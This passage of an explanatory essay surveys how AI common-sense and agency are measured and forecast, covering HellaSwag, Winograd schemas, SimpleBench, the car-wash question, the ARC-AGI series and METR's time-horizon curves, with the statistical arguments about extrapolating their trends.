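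The human scores are also unreliable. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists inconsistent human baselines among the common failings of reasoning tests. The HellaSwag figure, for example, is a majority vote of five people. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues also took a majority vote, from annotators who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test. A model that reaches either figure has outperformed the typical individual, so models may have passed ordinary people somewhat earlier than the usual dates suggest.

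Leakage seems not to be the main problem in HellaSwag, though it is usually the first explanation people suggest. A model trained on much of the internet may have read a test and its answers, and the training questions for one popular version of the Winograd test overlap heavily with the standard 273 sentences. But in HellaSwag, a small Llama model kept the same answer on 69% of questions when the question text was removed, and more than a third of those answers were wrong, which memorising the correct answers wouldn't explain. Chizhov and colleagues also found that models were no more likely to keep an answer when HellaSwag's training set contained a similar question. They couldn't rule out leakage in models whose training data is secret, which includes nearly all of the best ones.

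It is unclear how far these complaints apply to current models. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which scores fell significantly once researchers removed the artefacts and marked more strictly, but they note that the systems tested had been trained specifically for pronoun problems. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the Winograd schemas without such training, so its result is harder to attribute to a trick learned for one test, though its training data might have included some of the sentences. Kocijan and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that common sense remained largely unsolved, but their evidence came from systems of that period and is a weak guide to models four years newer.

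Their suggestion for better tests has held up. They doubted that any large set of short, similar questions could test common sense, and proposed tasks such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Almost no common-sense benchmark of the time let a model answer in its own words. The Earthborne Rangers experiments are closer to what they proposed, but were designed to measure agency. If common sense means using what one knows without being prompted, it is difficult to test separately from agency.

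### Extending a percentage

Even if HellaSwag scores are taken at face value, extending their trend in a straight line gives an impossible result. The best score rose from 47.3% in May 2019 to 93.9% in March 2021, or about 2.1 points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in June 2021 and 113% by the end of that year.

The usual fix is to convert the percentage p into odds, p/(1 − p), which is the number of right answers for each wrong one and has no upper limit. The odds rose from 0.9 to 15.4 in 22 months, doubling about every 5.4 months. Another year at that rate would give odds of about 72, or a score of 98.6%. That score is possible, but HellaSwag's faults make scores above 95% meaningless. Even a valid score of 99.9% would only measure performance on questions as hard as HellaSwag's. The curve gives no information about when models will manage something harder,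 which is what a forecaster wants to know.

Zellers and colleagues used a different extrapolation in the original paper. They fitted a curve to existing models' scores against training time and extended it to the human level. They estimated that reaching that level would take 10⁹ hours on a fast graphics processor of the day, or more than 100,000 years, assuming no improvement in algorithms. Less than two years later, UNICORN came within two points of the human score, starting from a model that Google had trained in 2019. The curve may have been sound under its assumption, but the estimate was wrong because algorithms did improve.

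### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Extrapolation is even harder if abilities arrive without warning as models grow. Kocijan and colleagues mention that others have called the fast rise in Winograd scores an "emergent capability". The idea comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 used "emergent" for an ability that larger models have but small ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. They collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

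Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the models' answers. For example, a test might ask for a sum with a ten-digit answer and give credit only if all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, then earns credit with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
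|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The values in the left column rise fairly evenly, while those in the right column stay near zero and then rise sharply. Multiple-choice marking can have the same effect. A model that gives the correct reading of a pronoun a probability of 49% gets no credit, but at 51% it gets full credit. If many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same time, the score jumps even though the model has hardly changed.

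This seems to explain many of the graphs, but the jumps still matter. Harsh marking is often realistic, since a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong place. A forecaster also has to know about the smooth quantity in advance, and what level of it the task requires.

The Winograd scores fit neither account very well. Published results on the standard set rose quickly but in steps, from 57.1% and 63.7% in 2018 to 70.7%, 72.5%, 75.1% and then 90.1% in 2019. The last and largest step had little to do with model size. The system that scored 72.5% used BERT and the one that scored 90.1% used RoBERTa, and the large versions of these models have 340 million and 355 million parameters. RoBERTa had been trained more carefully and on more text, and Sakaguchi and colleagues then trained it on their roughly 40,000 new problems. No one could have predicted the jump from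 a graph of score against model size, even with more lenient scoring.

More recent work suggests that average scores across tests are easier to predict than scores on individual tests. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI reported how accurately one could predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, for models trained with ten times more computing power. Predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult tasks and by about 18 for single tasks, an error large enough to confuse a mediocre score with an excellent one. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, who had led the work on UNICORN, worked with Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho to re-examine published attempts to predict test scores from how well smaller models predict text. They found that the scores followed a simple, regular trend in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to the set-up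 could alter the trend completely.

### From one test to the next

These test results support Barnett's observation that models soon pass whatever test people set them. Models took about nine years to pass Winograd schemas, but only three to pass CommonsenseQA and under two to come within two points of the human score on HellaSwag. The results also support Erdil's observation that models then fail new questions that people find no harder. One paper reports that RoBERTa scored 90.1% on Winograd schemas but 79.1% on WinoGrande. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG but 47.3% on HellaSwag.

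Those falls do not measure how much common sense the models lacked, however, because the questions in the new tests were selected for being ones that models of this kind got wrong. PIQA, for example, was filtered with BERT, and BERT then scored below an older OpenAI model that it beat on most other benchmarks. A low first score is partly a product of this selection, and the fast recovery is partly due to newer models not sharing the filtering model's particular weaknesses.

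Zellers and colleagues wrote that when models solved HellaSwag, researchers should collect another set of questions in the same format and see where models failed. Repeated often enough, this process will always produce both a new failure and a fast gain, regardless of how common sense itself is changing. To calculate a rate of improvement, someone would have to establish how much harder each test is than the one before, which the percentages don't measure. For example, an 11-point drop from Winograd schemas to WinoGrande could represent six months or six years of progress.

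## Whether new everyday failures count against progress

A model that passes one test of common sense usually fails another soon afterwards. Erdil and Barnett agreed on this in their podcast but drew opposite conclusions from it.

Erdil saw models solve one puzzle and then fail another that people would find no harder, and nobody knew how many such puzzles were left. Developers can also train a model on any puzzle that becomes well known, but that may not help it solve the next one. Erdil was arguing against a popular picture in which models had a toddler's abilities in 2019 and then progressed to those of high-school students, undergraduates and PhDs. If models developed like that, a forecaster could see which stage they had reached and how fast they were advancing.

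Erdil's example came from Yann LeCun, who said in a 2022 interview that if you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it. Models were soon answering such questions well. Barnett counted this among the many cases in which critics chose an example to show models' limits and models later solved it. Erdil took it as a warning against lists of missing abilities. He argued that while models were bad at everything, nobody could tell which weakness mattered most, and each time models overcame one, people noticed another that had been there all along, so somebody in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems remained.

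Barnett replied that critics try many things and report the one that goes wrong. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model gets one everyday question in a thousand wrong, and a million people each ask it ten questions. They will find about 10,000 failures, and the funniest will go viral. If the next model gets only one question in a hundred thousand wrong, the same people will still find about 100 failures, so viral failures would keep appearing even though the error rate had fallen a hundredfold.

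Erdil thought this missed the important criticism, which is that models know more than any employee but are far less useful, whereas a person who is bad at one thing can still hold down a job. He said people collect odd failures because they sense that something is missing and are trying to identify it. Barnett thought much of the disagreement was about transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves a model at others. If transfer is strong, solving one puzzle also solves many that nobody has thought of yet, but if it is weak, developers have to fix them one at a time.

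Models could solve the next test quickly under either view, so a quick solution wouldn't show which is right. If Erdil is right, critics should be able to keep writing questions that nearly everyone gets right and the best models get wrong. Barnett's view implies that such questions should become harder to write, and that the questions models still get wrong should increasingly be ones that many people get wrong too. It also implies that gains should carry over to reworded questions and to tests in other formats.

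### SimpleBench

Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, created SimpleBench in 2024 to collect questions that ordinary people could answer but models couldn't. In one, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes, and the model must say how many whole cubes are left. The question looks like an algebra problem, but the answer is none, because the ice melts in the hot pan. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the set as 213 multiple-choice questions, with six options each, about space, time, social situations and tricks of wording. Philip keeps nearly all of them private.

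He first wrote that English speakers could score 90% or more, while leading models scored under 50%. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, nine people later averaged 83.7%.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
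| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The last score comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. Models seem to have passed people in the summer of 2026, but the human sample of nine is too small to date this precisely. Each person answered 25 questions, giving 225 answers and a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true human average could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Doroshenko noted in a newsletter on AI leaderboards that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 79.6%, within that range, before Fable 5 overtook it.

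SimpleBench gives a usable trend. Between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, the odds of a right answer doubled about every six and a half months. Someone extending that rate in November 2025 would have predicted a score of about 90% for the following September, less than four points above the actual score. The questions are private and haven't changed, so the trend doesn't depend on comparing different tests. But Philip chose questions that were hard for the models of 2024, so the trend can't show how models would do on a new set chosen to be hard for today's models.

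### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk. The post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), and other people began testing models systematically.

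In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Only driving gets the car there, and 11 of the 53 models gave that answer on the first attempt. When he asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Most of the wrong answers gave the short distance and the fuel saved as reasons to walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. A data company put the same question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose to drive.

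The answers didn't follow general ability closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, was right every time, while GPT-5.2 never was. Perplexity's Sonar was right once, arguing that walking burns calories and growing food causes pollution. It made the same argument in the ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. The wording around the question also made a large difference. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 when its instructions were only a short reasoning template. With the same template inside longer instructions like those companies use in products, it was right 6 times out of 20 in one version and never in another.

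Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking. Distance should weaken that preference for a trip to a coffee shop but shouldn't matter for a car wash, because the car has to be there. Yet the preference faded with distance in much the same way in both cases. Mentioning the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount, as if the need for a car were one more consideration to weigh against the short walk. Six models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

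They also wrote 500 prompts with hidden conditions of several kinds, such as a copy shop being unable to certify documents. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 84.2% on the prompts where the condition applied, but only 61.5% where something had to be physically present, as with the car.

### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a machine could learn a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape or to extend a line until it meets an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square correct. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks.

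Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules more complicated. A task may combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. Its makers list the human score as 100% because at least two of the two to ten people who tried each task solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the average tester scored only about 53%.

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with the median among people who finished the same level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, again puts the human score at 100%, but people solved the game in 68 of 151 attempts (45%) across twelve games listed in its *Measuring Human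 Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize tests models on version 3 in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of a long session.

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April–May 2025 | 53% | 3% | | |
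| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | | 37.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | | | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

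The early scores on version 3 gave almost no indication of the later ones. When ARC Prize launched the test, the best models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). About five weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. At that rate, the score would double about every seven weeks and reach about 2% by early September, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Around June, ARC Prize changed the standard instructions to encourage models to carry notes forward, which may explain part of the rise but can hardly explain most of it.

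ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests another reason for the jump. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, but until then it gets almost nowhere. A moderate improvement in figuring out rules could therefore raise the score enormously. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but in the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

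### How long each test lasted

A forecaster might look for a trend in how quickly models master each new test. The table gives the time from publication until the best model came within about two points of the human score. No model has come that close to 100% on version 2 of ARC-AGI, so the table uses the best score so far.

| Test | Published | Human score | Best model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
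| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 92–96% | 90.1%, November 2019 | More than 8 years |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 88.9% | 89.4%, December 2021 | About 3 years |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 93.9%, March 2021 | 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 98% | 98.5%, by June 2026 | At most 79 months |
| SimpleBench | September 2024 | 83.7% | 81.9%, June 2026 | 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, average tester | March 2025 | About 53% | Passed between December 2025 and June 2026 | 9–15 months |
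| ARC-AGI-2, all tasks | March 2025 | 100% | 95.8%, November 2026 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted | March 2026 | 100% | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | March 2026 | 100% | 79%, November 2026 | Not yet, after 8 months |

Lifespans have tended to shorten, though ARC-AGI-1 lasted years longer than HellaSwag, which came out the same year. But a list like this would probably show shorter lifespans for newer tests anyway, because a test from 2026 can only have a completed lifespan if models mastered it within months, while a test from 2011 could have taken more than eight years.

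Extrapolating the lifespans also gives absurd results. The three versions of ARC-AGI lasted about 79, 20 and 5 months, each roughly a quarter as long as the one before. Suppose that pattern continued and each new version came out as soon as models mastered the last. All the later versions together, however many there were, would last

5 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 5/3 months.

Nobody could even write the tests that fast. The pattern also holds only if the adapted set-up counts, because version 3 is still unsolved on the standard one.

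The human scores are more informative. In 2019 people scored about 95% on the written tests that the best models failed. They later scored 84% on SimpleBench and about 53% on ARC-AGI-2, and fewer than half of their attempts at ARC-AGI-3 succeeded. Barnett's view predicts this decline, as critics have to use questions that people also find hard. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because HellaSwag's is a majority vote and ARC-AGI-1's comes from two people. But ARC Prize's plans also fit Barnett's view. For its next tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement, which are not everyday abilities.

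### Patching or general progress

If developers had only patched the failures that critics made famous, models should do much worse on variations they haven't seen. Li and colleagues built a test that can detect this. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one version a hidden condition applies, and in the other it doesn't. For example, an errand might involve a couch, which nobody can carry home, or a lamp, which anyone can. A model that has merely learned to say "drive" gets the couch right and the lamp wrong. They measured

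S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A perfect reasoner scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes numbers that invite calculation, but the model has to object instead of producing a plan. A strong model attempted each draft request, and if it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. Four models took both tests.

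| | Cautious choice when the condition applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | S | SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 41.2% |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | |

The best model did about as well as people on the paired questions. Li and colleagues had fixed the questions before any model saw them, so this result is hard to explain by training on one viral question. All ten models they tested were too cautious more often than they missed a condition, so a test with only the versions where the condition applies would have overrated them all. The models still had weaknesses, such as choosing to drive only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted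 to a car.

SaliTrap gives Erdil better support. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, on impossibilities that most people would recognise if someone pointed them out. The models usually recognised them too when Wu and colleagues asked about them separately, so they had failed to use knowledge they had. But Wu and colleagues chose the questions because they defeated a model, and they state that the scores don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The two DeepSeek models scored higher than the other two on the paired questions but well below them on SaliTrap. Choosing between two options and objecting to an impossible request evidently depend on different habits, so neither score measures a single ability whose growth one could extrapolate.

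The tests also give different results for simple fixes. Wu and colleagues found that a few added instructions raised SaliTrap scores substantially. Li and colleagues tried twelve combinations of instructions and models on their paired questions, and only one produced a reliable gain, of 0.04. The results probably differ because every SaliTrap question contains a trap, so instructions that make a model suspicious of everything will raise its score. On the paired questions, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more suspicious in this way. It found hardly any more real conditions and imagined more that didn't exist.

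Keeping test questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on many puzzles of the same format. ARC Prize's results suggest that such training matters for some models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 of the benchmark, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. On version 3, however, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Differences in set-up may account for part of this gap. The Decoder reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves, and that OpenAI claimed a score higher than Opus 5's 30.2% after letting the model keep it.

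Some scaffolds are themselves patches. The technical report for ARC-AGI-3 describes one that researchers designed around a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's adapted set-up contains nothing about any particular game. It only gives the model a better way to keep track of its own reasoning, and the games in that test were not public. Fixes for individual games therefore can't explain its 99.9% score, although training on many similar games might.

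## Time horizon: measuring agency by how long tasks take people

Scores on HellaSwag, SimpleBench and ARC-AGI can't form one long trend, because nobody knows how much harder each test is than the one before. METR avoided this problem by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts three-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, which can also be used to compare GPT-2 with the models of 2026.

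David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, explained the choice in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. People had usually shown that models were getting smarter by finding questions that fewer and fewer humans could answer. But models that could solve olympiad problems still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to capture that gap, so it tried to leave expertise out of the measurement by timing only people who already had it. Rein suggested that this leaves something like the number of actions a task requires, which may be closer to agency, though he said he didn't want to overclaim.

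### From tasks to a curve

The original suite, described by Kwa and colleagues, had 170 tasks in three sets. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each.

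| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom graphics-processor code |

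METR wrote the shortest tasks because the oldest models couldn't do longer ones. In the first version of the paper, METR acknowledged that tasks of less than a minute test knowledge and don't require agency. So the earliest part of the trend, when the best models had horizons of a few seconds, doesn't measure agency.

METR then timed people on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals with about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. METR chose the geometric mean because times tend to differ by ratios, and one very slow person would otherwise dominate the result. For 21 tasks, METR had to estimate the length itself. On RE-Bench, people instead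 had eight hours to score as high as they could, and their average score became the pass mark for models.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new results. A simple scaffold lets the model run Python code and command-line programs, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

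Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with β = 1 a task twice as long has half the odds. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. METR finds h and β separately for each model, and it gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability q is

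h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β),

as Alexander Barry of METR (2026) shows in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. For an 80% horizon, the bracket equals 1/4.

Suppose a model had the following success rates, averaged over many tasks of each length. The figures are invented.

| Task length | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
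| 2 hours | 29% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β very close to 1. The 50% horizon is therefore an hour, and the 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes.

Now suppose a second model has the same success rates, except that it completes 40% of the four-hour tasks instead of 22%. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to about 75 minutes but lowers the 80% horizon to about 11 minutes, even though the second model does no worse at any task length. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so fitting it to the better results on long tasks also changes it for short ones. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) warns about this effect in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. He says the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought, and he recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

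### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps little on the tasks that such a model consistently fails.

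The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The people METR timed were also new to the work. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the staff who maintained one of METR's own code repositories, using a handful of real problems from it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If those ratios held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond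 to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knew the project well.

For the same reasons, the horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. Kwa says some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

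### The half-life of an agent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes that agents fail more often at longer tasks because they run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, since it would have to get through two eight-hour stretches in a row. Its chance of success would halve with each added horizon of eight hours, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with each half-life.

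The horizons at other success rates follow directly. Let s be the chance of getting through one minute's worth of work. The chance of completing a task of t minutes is s^t. By definition, s^T₅₀ = 0.5 and s^T_q = q, where T_q is the horizon at success rate q. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other gives

T_q / T₅₀ = ln q / ln 0.5.

For q = 0.8 the ratio is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, if each of three stretches of work has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³ = 51%. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. If horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

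Ord drew this curve over METR's graphs for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others. It also needs only one adjustable number instead of two. But he made the comparison by eye, and the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons doesn't settle which curve is better. Ord's curve predicts a ratio of 0.32, which is somewhat higher than the range of a sixth to a quarter that Kwa and colleagues found. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, an unintended penalty of a kind that tends to flatten curves. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for the same model that month as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which is higher than Ord's prediction.

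People clearly didn't follow the constant-rate curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so a constant rate predicts about 0.4% success at that length, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but he also noted that combining people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

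Gus Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose chance of failing changes with age. If the curve's extra parameter, k, is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the idea of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

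The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. The table compares three hypothetical agents, all with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fitted real models about equally well, each being the better fit for seven models. Ord noted that the two curves' 99% horizons could still differ by a factor of 20, and concluded that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain.

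A falling failure rate can result from mixing easy and hard tasks, so it can't show that agents settle into a task and recover from their errors, which would be evidence of agency. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Overall success is 47% at one hour and 44% at two, where a constant failure rate would have cut it to 22%. The overall failure rate falls sharply even though the rate for each kind of task stays the same, because nearly all the successes beyond the first hour come from easy tasks.

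*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Under a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, even a very precisely measured logistic or Weibull curve cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. GPT-5's tasks split into those it always completes and those it never completes, which suggests that difficulty does vary this much.

In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that doubling the number of steps in a task made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. If the same is true of real work, a sixteen-hour task is harder than two eight-hour tasks in a row, even before the agent has made a mistake.

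### Length, difficulty and agency

The horizon measures ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This was broadly true in the original data, where length accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success. To fit its curve, METR makes the stronger assumption that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's newer set of 228 tasks and 26 models. They used a version of the Rasch model, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Each AI has an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and

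ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ.

They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, and allowed each task to be somewhat harder or easier than its length suggests. The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so 5-minute and 25-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

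The flat stretch may partly reflect how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two such tasks can therefore take different amounts of time even if they require similar work.

The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, but most of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their statistical model's ability estimates, which are not in units of time, to compare them with METR's horizons. They matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's graph therefore seems to track a real ability at these tasks, even where the minutes on its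 axis are misleading.

The ability that time horizon measures need not be agency, however. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, observed that people who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may do it about as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers. Both tasks then count as the same length, though the equation is obviously harder. Rein replied that this was largely intended, because METR wanted to measure the work of carrying out a task separately from the knowledge it requires. He admitted that the tasks don't separate the two cleanly. One of the longest is to find two inputs that give the same output in an altered version of an old hashing algorithm, which depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

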